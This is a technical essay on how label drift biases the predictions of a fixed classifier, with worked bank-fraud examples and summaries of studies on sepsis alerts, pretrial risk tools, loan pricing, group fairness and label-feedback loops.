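### What inputs and scores leave open

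The argument has two premises:

1. Before labels arrive, an operator sees only the inputs of new cases and the scores that a fixed model calculates from them.
2. Different relations between inputs and labels can go with exactly the same inputs, and therefore with the same scores.

The operator therefore cannot tell which relation holds from inputs and scores alone, however much of this data they collect. They also cannot determine the prediction bias from it, because the bias is the gap between the scores and the true frequency of the label.

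The bank's classifier for new accounts illustrates the second premise. When 5% of applications were fraudulent, it flagged 8.25% of all applications, and now it flags 18%. The simplified version has only two scores, 42% for flagged applications and 1.6% for the rest, so the bank can see only the share of applications flagged.

If the change is a label shift, the base rate is now 20%, as calculated earlier. But it could also be a covariate shift, in which the bank simply receives more applications of the kind that was always risky. Flagged applications are then fraudulent as often as before, and so are the others:

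0.18 × 0.424 + 0.82 × 0.0163 = 0.090

The base rate in that case is 9%.

| Per 10,000 new applications | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Average score | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Fraudulent | 2,000 | 898 |
| Fraudulent among the flagged | 1,400 (78%) | 764 (42%) |
| Fraudulent among the rest | 600 (7.3%) | 134 (1.6%) |

The bank sees only the first two rows, which are identical. The scores are right under covariate shift, but under label shift they are, on average, less than half of what they should be. Without any assumption about the shift, the 18% is compatible with every base rate from 0% to 100%, because the inputs don't limit how often each kind of application is fraudulent.

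When only the definition of a label changes, the inputs and scores may stay the same. Suppose 3% of applicants have always invented an employer, and the bank starts to count this as fraud. The same people apply, the classifier still flags 8.25% of them and the average score is still 5%, but the fraud rate is now 8%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits Žliobaitė with pointing out in 2010 that nobody can detect such a change without labels.

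Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if further assumptions determine P_new(y|x), the probability of each label given the input in the new data. Prediction sets have the same problem. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two populations with identical inputs that need different cut-offs for including a label in the set. Without new labels, any method that covers every class in both populations must give one of them larger sets than it needs.

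Experiments show the same limit. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) used 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club and reversed the labels of up to 25% of each year's loans. Four monitors, which tracked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence, gave exactly the same readings as before. The readings could not have changed, because none of the monitors uses labels, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the set-up. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled a model's estimates of its own errors over 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The pooled estimates detected failure with an AUROC of 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.5 when only the labels had changed.

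The unaltered loan data are more informative about ordinary use. Solozobov's model was built from 2008 loans, and by 2012 all four monitors had triggered, so the combined alarm was at its maximum and stayed there. Between 2013 and 2015, the measured distance between the current distribution of scores and that of 2008 fell by 40%, while the share of loans that defaulted rose from 16% to 20%. The large alarm showed that the borrowers had changed, but its size did not indicate how the defaults had changed.

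### What each assumption buys

One objection is that anyone monitoring a model has some background knowledge. The bank knows something about its customers and about crime, and a plausible assumption may be enough to determine whether the model is biased.

If we assume label shift, we can infer a base rate of 20% from the 18%. Lipton and colleagues proved that under label shift, with the conditions their estimator needs, the shares of predicted labels stay the same only if the base rates do. A steady share of flags would then prove that the base rate had not changed.

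Assuming covariate shift allows even stronger conclusions. For every kind of application that appeared in the training data, a score that was right before is still right, so the average score gives the new base rate and there is no bias. Other assumptions fall between label shift and covariate shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the label and some of the inputs to change together, as long as the other inputs relate to them as before. If the classes also have sufficiently distinct patterns in those other inputs, the unlabelled data determine the new distribution.

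A definition change fits neither label shift nor covariate shift. If the bank assumes label shift after it starts to count invented employers, it will conclude from the steady 8.25% flag rate that the base rate is still 5%, when it is 8%.

The data can sometimes refute an assumption. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) explains that, under label shift, the new inputs are a mixture of the old classes' inputs. The share of flags must therefore lie between 5%, the rate for honest applications, and 70%, the rate for frauds. A share of 3% would rule out label shift, apart from sampling error, but 18% doesn't confirm it. Using all the inputs makes the test stricter, but it can still be inconclusive. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the new inputs are a perfect mixture of the old classes, yet covariate shift explains them equally well. The classifier's error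 rate differs between the two explanations, so no single estimate of it can be right under both.

Choosing between the assumptions therefore depends on knowing what caused the change. Label shift would be the better assumption after a large leak of identity documents, and covariate shift after an advertising campaign that attracted riskier customers. If both happened in the same month, neither calculation would be right.

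Some methods nevertheless do well without an explicit assumption. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. They then use the share of new cases above the same threshold to estimate the model's current accuracy. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on corrupted images, recreated data sets and new subpopulations. This is good evidence that a model's confidence often falls when its inputs become harder. But all of these changes affect the inputs. If only the definition of the label changed, the estimate would stay the same, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail for some kinds of shift.

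### Confidence from the old conditions

A model can remain confident, and so seem healthy, after conditions change, because its confidence reflects the conditions in which it was trained. After the label shift, the classifier still gives unflagged applications a score of 1.6%. If the bank accepts all of them, it expects 134 frauds among them per 10,000 applications received, but the actual number is 600.

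Comparing several models may not reveal the bias, because models trained on the same old labels can agree with one another and be wrong by the same amount. According to Solozobov, monitors that measure disagreement between models miss this shared error, and monitors that measure uncertainty miss predictions that are confident but wrong.

### Metrics that stay the same

Even after the labels arrive, a dashboard with the wrong metrics can fail to show the bias. The table shows the same classifier before and after the label shift, with complete and correct labels in both columns.

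| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Fraudulent among flagged applications | 42% | 78% |
| Actual frauds divided by frauds expected from the scores | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Unflagged frauds per 10,000 applications | 150 | 600 |

Label shift leaves the first three measures unchanged. The fourth appears to improve, because staff who investigate flagged applications now find fraud nearly twice as often. Only the last two rows show a problem, and an operator who monitors the AUROC alone would have no reason to look at them.

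### Late labels

Solozobov puts the label delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A lender that checks its model against completed loans therefore sees how the model performed one to three years ago.

Automatic detectors have the same difficulty. Many watch for a rise in the model's error rate, which requires labels soon after the predictions (Xu and Klabjan, *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, 2020). *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes an experiment with such a detector on a stream of 100,000 cases. When the labels arrived 10,000 cases late, its alarms came about 10,000 cases late too.

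To get an earlier warning, Xu and Klabjan combine the delayed error rate with five other signals, four of which need no labels. Those four can reveal a change in the inputs within one batch, but they would miss a change in how the labels are defined. The system could detect that change only after labels arrive, from the other two signals.

Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, estimated how waiting for labels affects malware detection. Security companies get reliable labels by running suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer, but its capacity is limited, so some files have to queue. In simulations with Android apps, the researchers added up the malicious files that the detector missed in each period, counting a file again for every period it stayed undetected. Label delays raised this total by about 50% on average.

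Incomplete labels can be more misleading than no labels. Suppose half of all frauds are discovered within a month, and the bank treats an application as honest until it learns otherwise. A month after the label shift, it has recorded fraud in 10% of the new applications. The average score is 9%, so the model looks well calibrated, although the true rate is 20%. The bank could avoid this mistake by comparing the new applications with earlier ones at the same age. At the old base rate, it would have recorded fraud in only 2.5% of applications after a month, so 10% is a fourfold increase.

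### Test sets with old labels

Many organisations regularly run their model on the same test set. As long as the model also stays the same, only a software fault can change the result. The test therefore gives no information about new cases or new rules.

When the bank lowered its limit on outgoing money, the AUROC of its model for suspicious accounts fell from 0.78 to 0.65. If the test labels still used the old limit, the bank would continue to measure 0.78 every month.

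Adding recent cases to the test set helps only if their labels follow the current rule. If reviewers still use last year's instructions, the labels will be out of date even though the inputs are recent.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call labels selective when the decision that a model supports determines which cases get a label, as with rejected loan applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalised the problem using the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person.

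The missing share can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to Lending Club from 2012. The 53,367 that led to loans had a default rate of 16%. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. If all of them had, the default rate for all applicants would have been 2.2%, and if none had, it would have been 89%. Neither extreme is believable, but the repayment records don't rule out either one.

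Selective labels can hide drift among rejected cases. Suppose the bank turns down every flagged application without investigating it. Honest people from a new country then start to apply, and the classifier flags many of them. The 42% score for flagged applications is now much too high. But the bank can check calibration only on the applications it accepted, where the 1.6% score may still be right. The error could continue indefinitely, even if the bank retrained the model on its records, because they would contain no evidence of the error.

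Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) applies it to a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and notes earlier doubts about such methods. The bank had declined the people it considered most likely to default, so repayment by accepted applicants is a poor guide to how the others would have repaid.

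In medicine this problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983 on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers could check only in patients selected for a more definitive test. The direction of the error depends on which patients are selected. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates hospitals that mostly label cases close to the model's decision boundary, and others that mostly label cases far from it. Cases near the boundary are usually the hardest, so a model tested mainly on them tends to look worse than it is, while one tested mainly on cases far from the boundary tends to look better. If a hospital starts to label more of the easy cases, the apparent improvement could hide a real decline in the model's performance.

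### Four clinical systems in use

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicts whether an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and system B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D uses scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during the study, so any change in performance came from the conditions of use.

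The table compares the original validation with the first six months of use and the period after that. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
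| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the slope fell by 0.13 in the first six months, while the AUROC fell by only 0.01. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration generally worsened before discrimination, and the order was the same when the early period was three or nine months long. The evidence is strongest for A and B. In system D, the AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest decline of the four, so worsening calibration was not a clear early sign there. The two measures also have different scales, so it is hard to say which fell more.

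System A's labels arrived within one to three days, so an operator who recalculated its calibration every month could have seen the decline early. Label delay therefore cannot explain why a problem like system A's would go unnoticed. The delay would have mattered more for system C, whose labels took two to eight weeks.

Label shift explains little of this decline. It would have left the slopes at 1, but they fell in all four systems. The share of patients with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in system A and between 6.4% and 7.0% in system B. Changes of that size could shift the calibration intercept by at most 0.05 in system A and 0.10 in system B, but it shifted by about 0.4 in both.

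Kopanitsa found that the decline was more strongly associated with problems in the supply of data, such as missing inputs, late inputs and changes in which inputs were available. In systems A and B, the missing items were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and parts of the clinical notes. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, where a more negative number means a stronger association with a falling slope.

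| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in available inputs | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Poor calibration was more than twice as strongly associated with missing inputs as with outcome prevalence in all four systems. In C and D, the association with prevalence could have been due to chance. An operator who assumed that poor calibration meant a change in prevalence would probably have made the wrong repair in every system.

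The study does not fully rule out label drift. Its regressions show only associations, so some other change in the hospital could have caused both the missing data and the poor calibration. Outcome prevalence varied too little to show what effect a large change would have had. The outcomes also came from routine records, and a labelling change that added some patients and removed as many others would not alter the prevalence figures. If busy staff enter vital signs late, they may also record diagnoses differently, and the link between missing data and poor calibration would then partly reflect a labelling change.

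Kopanitsa studied one organisation and excluded systems whose developers often retrained them or changed their thresholds. The sample leaves out operators who may have noticed a decline and corrected it, so it cannot show how often such declines go unnoticed. Staff also acted on the predictions. If an alert led to earlier treatment that prevented the predicted outcome, the correct warning would look like a false alarm in the records.

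## How biased predictions corrupt decisions

A biased score does damage only through the decisions people base on it, and some decisions are much more sensitive to the bias than others. The simplest decision is a choice between two actions, such as the bank's choice to accept or reject each application for a new account. The bank can mistakenly reject an honest applicant (a false alarm) or accept a fraudulent one (a miss).

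### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss and p the probability that an application is fraudulent. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and accepting it costs p × C_FN. Rejection is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes cost the same, the decision threshold is 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, so the bank can keep it when fraud becomes more common, provided that the model's predicted probability of fraud is still right.

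An uncorrected score is no longer p. When the share of stolen identities rose from 5% to 20%, the correct odds became 4.75 times the classifier's odds. An application now has a 50% chance of being fraudulent when its score has odds of 1/4.75, which is a score of about 17%. In general, if the costs call for a threshold t and the odds have changed by a factor F, the right cut-off on the old score is

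t / (t + (1 − t) × F)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, a bank that keeps its cut-off at 50% therefore makes the wrong decision on every application with a score between 17% and 50%. Many of these applicants are honest, but accepting them all costs more than rejecting them all. The table assumes that each kind of mistake costs 1,000 euros.

| Score | Correct probability | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of rejecting | Avoidable cost with the cut-off at 50% |
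|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | €345 | €655 | €0 |
| 20% | 54% | €543 | €457 | €86 |
| 30% | 67% | €671 | €329 | €341 |
| 49% | 82% | €820 | €180 | €641 |
| 60% | 88% | €877 | €123 | €0 |

The most expensive mistakes are among applications just below the old cut-off, which the bank considers borderline. If the base rate instead falls from 20% to 5%, the right cut-off on the old score is 83%, and the bank wrongly rejects everyone who scores between 50% and 83%.

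In the simplified classifier with two scores, flagged applications had a 42% chance of being fraudulent at the old base rate. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the bank did best to accept everyone, which meant 500 misses per 10,000 applications. Rejecting the flagged applications would have caused 475 false alarms and still left 150 misses. At the new base rate, accepting everyone means 2,000 misses, while rejecting the flagged applications would mean 400 false alarms and 600 misses. Because the classifier still gives flagged applications a score of 42%, the bank keeps accepting everyone and makes twice as many mistakes as it needs to.

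### When the bias does no harm

With a threshold of 10%, the same bias would not have changed any decision. Flagged applications score 42% instead of the correct 78%, both above the threshold, and unflagged applications score 1.6% instead of 7.3%, both below it. The decisions stay correct until the base rate passes about 26%, when unflagged applications also have more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent.

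A fixed capacity can also protect decisions from this bias. If staff can investigate 100 applications a week and always take the highest scores, they need only the order of the scores, which label shift preserves. The bias still matters when a manager decides how many investigators to employ, because that decision depends on how much fraud an additional investigation is likely to find.

The protection is lost if staff rank cases by expected loss, which is the score multiplied by the amount at stake. Label shift preserves the order of the probabilities, but it can change the order of the expected losses. For example, one application might have a score of 60% and 1,000 euros at stake, and another a score of 30% and 1,800 euros. The old scores give expected losses of 600 and 540 euros, so the first application ranks higher. The corrected probabilities of 88% and 67% give 877 and 1,207 euros,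 so the second should rank higher.

### Totals and trends

Some users of a classifier use only the totals it produces. A national statistics office might run one over aerial photographs of roofs and publish the number of houses with solar panels. Random errors tend to cancel in a total, but errors that mostly go in one direction make the published number too high or too low.

*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of correcting such counts under label shift. One is the confusion-matrix method described earlier. The other, the calibration estimator, assumes that each predicted label is still right as often as it was in an old test set. For the bank, it gives a fraud rate of 9.0%, the figure calculated earlier for a covariate shift, but the true rate after the label shift is 20%.

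Meertens and his co-authors derived the bias of this estimator:

bias ≈ −δ × T / (β × (1 − β))

Here δ is the change in the base rate since the test set, and β is the share of cases the classifier flagged at the old base rate α. T measures the classifier's errors and equals α × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − α) × specificity × (1 − specificity). For the bank, T is 0.056 and β is 0.0825, so the bias is −0.73 × δ. If the base rate rises by 15 points, the estimate is 11 points too low.

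The minus sign means that the estimate always understates the change. A statistics office would report too small an increase in solar panels as they spread and too small a decrease if people removed them. The bias grows in proportion to the change, and a larger test set does not reduce it. Meertens and colleagues also proved that the bias is never larger than the change. If neither sensitivity nor specificity exceeds some value p of at least 50%, the bias is at least 4p(1 − p) times the change. With p at 95%, the estimate misses at least 19% of any change. The bank's estimate misses far more than that minimum, because fraud is rare and the classifier misses 30% of it.

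When the base rate has not changed, the calibration estimator is better than the confusion matrix because its random error is smaller. Under the formulas from Meertens and his co-authors, with a test set of 1,000 applications and many new ones, the bank's standard error would be 0.6 points with the calibration estimator and 1.1 with the confusion matrix. This advantage disappears once fraud has risen by about 1.4 points. An analyst who chooses a method during a pilot project, when the test set and population still match, will therefore tend to choose the wrong one for regular use. The researchers advise against the calibration estimator for time series unless the office labels new data in every period.

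A margin of error calculated from the scores does not account for this bias. The average score of 10,000 new applications is 9.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7% to 9.3%. With a million applications, the interval would be ten times narrower but just as far from the true rate of 20%. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) shows this pattern in simulations, where some intervals that were not adjusted for the remaining bias contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

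Their remedy uses past estimates for which the true labels eventually arrived. The analyst calculates how far each proxy estimate (one based on a stand-in for true labels, such as a model's predictions) was from the true one, subtracts the average discrepancy from the new estimate and widens the interval to reflect how much the discrepancies varied. The researchers tested this on comments from 25 online publications, using a text classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments in each. The classifier's 95% intervals overlapped those from human labels for 64% of publications, and the adjusted ones did for 96%. The adjustment widened the intervals from half the width of those from human labels to 1.3 times their width.

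Overlap is a lenient test, because two intervals can overlap even when the classifier's interval does not contain the true value. The test also covers differences between publications, whereas drift is a difference between periods. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment of this kind can correct for a change unlike any in the past. If the bank's average score had typically been within about a percentage point of the eventual fraud rate, the adjusted interval would run from about 7% to 11%, still far below 20%.

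### Loan prices

A lender that sets interest rates from scores has no safe distance from a threshold, because every price depends on the exact probability. Suppose a lender pays 3% for the money it lends and recovers 40% of a loan that defaults. On a one-year loan with default probability p, it breaks even at the interest rate r for which

(1 − p) × (1 + r) + 0.40 × p = 1.03

For a borrower with a 5% chance of default, the break-even rate is 6.3%. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default, this borrower's risk rises to 9.5% and the break-even rate to 9.6%. (Lending Club's rise from 16% to 20%, mentioned earlier, multiplied the odds by 1.3.) A lender that still charges 6.3% gets back, on average, only what it lent, and loses the 3% it paid for the money.

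The error is much larger for risky borrowers. Someone with a score of 1% pays 3.6% interest but should pay 4.3%, while someone with a score of 20% pays 18.8% but should pay 34.5%. If competitors have updated their models, the lender's offers look most attractive to the borrowers it loses the most on. Its applicants then become riskier, so a label shift across the economy also causes a covariate shift for the lender.

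Recorded defaults can rise without justifying higher prices. If the lender starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, the default rate rises because the definition changed. Some of the borrowers newly counted as defaulted will catch up, so the average loss per default falls. If the lender raised p in the formula but kept the recovery at 40%, it would overcharge.

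### Bail after a reform

Courts in many American jurisdictions decide whom to release before trial with the help of risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Koepke and Robinson (2018) warned in *Danger Ahead* that tools built on data from before bail reforms would make "zombie predictions". For example, if a court starts sending text messages to remind people of their hearings, fewer will miss them, but the tool will keep predicting the old rate. Judges who trust it may then detain people or impose conditions on them because of a risk that the reform has reduced.

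In this argument, the base rate falls, but the change is probably not a pure label shift. Suppose reminders prevent a quarter of missed hearings at every level of risk. A person with a 40% chance of missing court now has a 30% chance, and one with a 10% chance now has a 7.5% chance. The odds fall by 36% for the first person and 27% for the second, so multiplying the odds by a single factor can't correct both predictions. In reality, reminders would help forgetful people more than people who intend to flee, so the error would differ between two defendants with the same score.

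Reforms can also raise the recorded rate. If judges release people they would once have detained, and those people are riskier than average, the share of released defendants who miss court may rise even though each person's risk has fallen. This rise would come from a change in who is in the data, complicated by selective labels, since missed court dates are recorded only for people who are released. Each jurisdiction would have to measure whether the drop in individual risk or the change in who is released has the larger effect.

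The tools also have prominent defenders. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had supported the tools, called for their abolition. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin replied in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021) that the tools predict new crime, including violent crime, much better than chance. They added that the alternative is a judge who skims a file for a few minutes, and that several studies found less detention when the tools informed decisions.

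None of this refutes the warning about outdated predictions. A tool can rank people well and still overestimate everyone's risk. The studies of detention compare courts' decisions with and without a tool, so they do not show how many more people a recalibrated tool would have helped to release. An outdated tool could easily be better than an unaided judge but worse than a recalibrated tool. Judges' intuitions may be outdated too, since judges also learned from cases before the reform. Desmarais and colleagues themselves call for retesting the tools at reasonable intervals, as the warning implies is necessary.

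Courts usually learn of new crime through arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant. If officers stop arresting people for a minor offence, the labelling changes, and the recorded rate of new crime falls while behaviour stays the same. Desmarais and her co-authors recommend also checking predictions against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports. These measures have their own faults, but a change in arrest policy would not affect them all equally.

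### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used tool that alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, at most one per patient per day. They compared the week that began three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the week that began three weeks after it.

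| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of their healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a share of only 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the number of alerts, which cancellations alone cannot cause.

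What caused the increase is unsettled, because Wong and colleagues counted alerts without checking whether they were right. There are at least three possibilities:

- More patients were severely ill, in ways the model had learned to recognise. The alerts were then as trustworthy as before, and the change was a label shift or a covariate shift.
- COVID-19 made patients without sepsis look like patients with it. This changes P(x|y), and many of the additional alerts were false.
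- The patients had sepsis caused by the coronavirus. Hospitals had built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so whether such an alert was right depends on what the label "sepsis" should cover.

The first explanation has some support, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The three explanations can also be true of different patients. Alert counts cannot show which explanation applies, and the case is better evidence that the workload created by a fixed model's alerts can jump within weeks than that the model's scores became biased.

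Pausing the alerts may have been reasonable even if they were accurate, because false alarms take staff time, which had become scarcer. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 10%, but if false alarms become three times as harmful, it rises to 25%. A threshold can therefore go out of date while the scores stay correct. The AUROC doesn't measure how often an alert is right or how repeated alerts affect the staff's work and trust. The value of a sepsis alert depends on both, according to the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026).

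Another sepsis study did check the decisions. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019, with a threshold of 10%. Among 100 new patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied. Sensitivity and specificity both fell. Label shift cannot explain this, so something besides the frequency of sepsis must have changed, such as the patients, their treatment or the records.

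### Unequal changes between groups

Base rates rarely change equally for everyone, so a correction based on the overall rate leaves some groups with worse decisions than others. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) note in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that people who open bank accounts fraudulently tend to impersonate older customers, who have larger lines of credit.

Suppose the bank trained its classifier when 20% of applications in every age group were fraudulent, and the bank rejects the applications that the classifier flags. Thieves then lose interest in older people's identities, and the fraud rate in the older group falls to 5%. Within each group, fraudulent and honest applications look as they did before.

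| Per 10,000 applications in each group | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 5% | 20% |
| Score of flagged applications | 78% | 78% |
| Actual fraud rate among them | 42% | 78% |
| Honest applicants rejected | 475 | 400 |
| Honest people among those rejected | 58% | 22% |
| Share of honest applicants rejected | 5% | 5% |

Most of the older people whom the bank now rejects are honest. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed fraud, the bank should accept them all, because rejecting them causes 475 false alarms and prevents only 350 frauds. But a fairness audit that compares false positive rates, as many do, would miss the problem because the rate is 5% in both groups. Detecting the error requires checking calibration within each group.

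A separate correction for each group repairs the bias. Multiplying older applicants' odds by 0.21, for example, lowers their score from 78% to 42%. Each correction requires a reliable base rate, which is hard to get for small groups. Correcting by age also makes age an explicit part of the decision, which the law may restrict.

Equal base rates do not guarantee equal treatment either. In one experiment, Pombal and colleagues made two groups equal in size and fraud rate, and added two artificial inputs that made fraud easier to detect in one of them. They then simulated fraudsters in that group who had learned to evade detection, which made the two inputs useless. The models that had looked best beforehand lost both accuracy and fairness, because they had relied on the two inputs and failed to learn other patterns that would still have worked.

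Retraining on new labels can restore accuracy but make a model less fair. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated loan approvals that at first depended only on income. The model gave income a weight of 9.3 and age a weight of almost zero. They then changed the data so that older people earned less and approval also depended on age. A model retrained for accuracy gave age a weight of −3.5, so it penalised older applicants. Retraining for fairness reduced accuracy.

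This is a change in P(y|x), and the right response depends on what the label means. In the simulation, the label is whether an applicant got a loan. If loan officers had started turning older people down without good reason, the accurate model would have learned to do the same. If the label had been repayment, the negative weight on age would at least have reflected a difference in risk, though a lender might still have reasons not to use it.

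### Decisions that produce the next labels

Pombal and colleagues report that it is common practice to record rejected applications as fraud, although nobody can confirm the fraud, and to train the next model on them. The next model therefore learns from the previous model's false alarms as if they were real fraud.

At the original base rate of 5%, the bank's classifier flags 825 of 10,000 applications, of which 350 are fraudulent and 475 are honest. The bank rejects all 825 and records them as fraud. It later discovers the 150 frauds among the applications it accepted.

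| | In the bank's records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 9.75% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
| Honest applicants rejected | 0 | 475 |

The classifier has changed how cases are labelled, so the records contain nearly twice as much fraud as actually occurred and no false alarms. A successor trained on these records will start with scores that are too high and will reject more honest people.

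Pombal and colleagues measured the effect on more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a model, added the applications it flagged to the data as confirmed frauds, then moved forward a month and repeated the process, for a total of four rounds. Each time, they set the threshold so that 5% of honest applicants would be rejected according to the recorded labels. By the last round, the share of honest older applicants who were actually rejected had risen from 8% to 30%, and the gap between older and younger applicants had widened.

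Setting a separate threshold for each age group is a common way to equalise false positive rates, but the gap still tended to grow because the thresholds relied on the same faulty labels. Dropping older data seemed to bring the believed and true rates closer together but to increase the difference between the groups.

The feedback mainly corrects scores that are too low, because the bank then accepts fraudsters, whose frauds eventually appear in the records and push later scores up. When scores are too high, the bank rejects honest people and never gets the repayment records that would show the scores were wrong.

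The harm that wrong labels do depends on how they arise. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) first trained a neural network on correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then corrupted the data for one class, cars, in several ways and continued training. In the version with feedback, each car had a 50% chance of getting a wrong label that depended on the network's prediction. This label was the network's second choice if it had recognised the car, or its mistaken prediction if it had not.

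| What happened to the data | Accuracy on cars afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels that depended on the network's predictions | 23% to 50% |
| Random wrong labels for half the cars | 92% to 94% |
| Random noise in the pictures of cars | 90% to 93% |
| Relabelling of the least certain pictures of all classes by the network itself | 91% to 94% |

Each range covers the averages for four lengths of training. In the first row, results varied widely between repetitions and did not steadily worsen with longer exposure. The training loss, which measures how well a network fits its current labels, rose briefly and then fell, so it was not a lasting sign of the problem.

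The second row has as high a rate of wrong labels as the first, but the network still performed well. This is probably because random errors are spread over nine other classes, so "car" is still by far the most common label for pictures of cars. Errors that follow the network's second choice are concentrated in one or two classes, perhaps "truck", so a wrong label can rival the right one in frequency. The bank's false alarms are concentrated in the same way, since they are all labeled "fraud" and the model predicts fraud for all of them.

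The last row is more surprising, because the network changed the labels of 36% to 70% of all pictures, depending on how long it trained. Feedback alone is evidently not enough to ruin a model. The network was already accurate when it started relabeling, so most of the labels it assigned were presumably right.

Zhang and his co-authors also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. They multiplied the correct answer by 1.25 for problems that mentioned percentages, fractions or ratios. Accuracy on these problems fell from 67% to about 6%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 77% to about 70%. The training loss fell almost to zero. In a version with feedback, where the model's own answers helped determine whether each problem had the true or the false answer, accuracy on the affected problems fell to 13%.

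The model correctly learned to match its labels. If the factor of 1.25 had been a new rule, such as a tax that every answer now had to include, the same results would have shown a successful update to a new definition. The loss would be the same in both cases, because it is computed only from the model's predictions and its labels.

In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested what data could undo such an error. They simulated a search for the best material in which a model chose its own experiments, and in 19 runs it came to favor the wrong region. Adding five observations from the region the model had neglected corrected all 19 runs, while adding ten from random locations corrected none. The researchers knew where the error was, which an operator usually does not. A bank is in a slightly better position because it knows which applications it has been rejecting. To learn whether it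 is right about them, it would have to accept a few, and some of those would be fraudulent.

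## Detecting label drift and choosing a response

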